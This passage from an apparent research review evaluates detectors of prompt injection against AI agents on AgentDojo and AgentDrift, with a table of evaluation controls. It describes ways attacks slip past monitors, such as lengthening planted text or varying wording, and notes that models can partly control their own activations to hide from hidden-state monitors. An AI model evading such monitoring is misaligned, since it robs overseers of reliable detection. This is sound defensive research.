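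Their lesson about rare attacks carries over fully, because it depends only on recall and the false positive rate. When 2% of runs were attacked, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6%, because normal runs were so much more common that false alarms outnumbered detected attacks. Precision also varied with the choice of normal cases, from 11.7% with ordinary harmless runs to 3.9% with harmless runs chosen to be difficult. In the eleven published evaluations the researchers reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

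The results on unfamiliar tools apply only partly to detectors that read a language model's hidden states. When the researchers hid every tool's name, the false positive rate of a detector that read the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, mainly because the detector replaced unknown tools with a placeholder that had never occurred in training. A language model doesn't need a placeholder because it reads a new tool's name and description as ordinary text.

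A detector that turned each step into a text embedding is a closer comparison. On task types and tools absent from training, its AUROC stayed above 0.90, but its threshold no longer worked well. Its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% on some task types, and its recall on banking tasks fell to 34.5%. Hidden-state detectors probably share this weakness, given how AcMAS behaved when its tasks changed.

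None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the benchmark wasn't too difficult. AgentDojo's attacks repeat a few phrases, which partly explains these results. At least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the clean runs, and searching for those strings gave an AUROC of 0.998. At least one also appeared in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the search mostly detects attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

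This matters for any hidden-state detector tested on AgentDojo, including those in many of the studies described so far. The agent reads the strings, so its hidden states can reflect them. A high AUROC on AgentDojo is weak evidence unless the detector also works on attacks with different wording.

One monitor did work on both benchmarks without being trained on either. This monitor, a language model, judged whether each action served the user's request without reading the tool results, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93. Abbasi and colleagues think this judgement may be closer to misbehaviour itself, but they couldn't establish that this explains the result.

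Length was again a misleading cue, but in the opposite direction from the example with five mails. Attacked runs in AgentDrift tended to have shorter tool results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted text, one detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent, but an attacker can easily choose the length of the planted text.

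### Controls for a test of hidden states

An evaluator of the mail agent's detector could use seven controls.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Error it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless text in the same place | Replaces the planted line with a harmless request of the same length and format | The detector responds to any added text or any instruction |
| Splits by task | Keeps all runs of a task together, in either the training data or the test | The detector recognises the task |
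| A withheld attack type | Keeps one type of attack out of training, layer selection and threshold setting | The detector depends on known attack phrases |
| Unfamiliar but legitimate tools | Adds harmless runs with tools that are absent from the reference set | The detector flags novelty |
| A text-only baseline | Trains a simple classifier on all the text the agent has read and written so far | The hidden states add nothing to the text |
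| Recall at a low false positive rate | Sets the threshold to flag 1% of clean runs or fewer, then measures recall | A good AUROC conceals poor recall at a usable threshold |
| Results per run | Counts each run once and resamples whole runs for confidence intervals | Many steps from a few runs make the result look too certain, or alarms add up over a run |

For the first control, a one-class detector's reference set should contain neither the planted texts nor their harmless replacements. If it contains the harmless texts, they will score as normal because they are familiar, and the comparison will favour the detector.

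Splitting the training and test data by task can change a detector's results a lot or hardly at all. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study of a detector called MCPShield, in which the AUROC of features based on tool names fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the training and test tasks no longer overlapped. On AgentDrift, the same kind of split hardly changed the results, because tasks of the same kind use the same tools. Testing a detector on new tasks with familiar tools therefore doesn't show that it will work with new tools.

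*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that models can partly control their own activations, so results on models that are not trying to hide may not apply to models that are.
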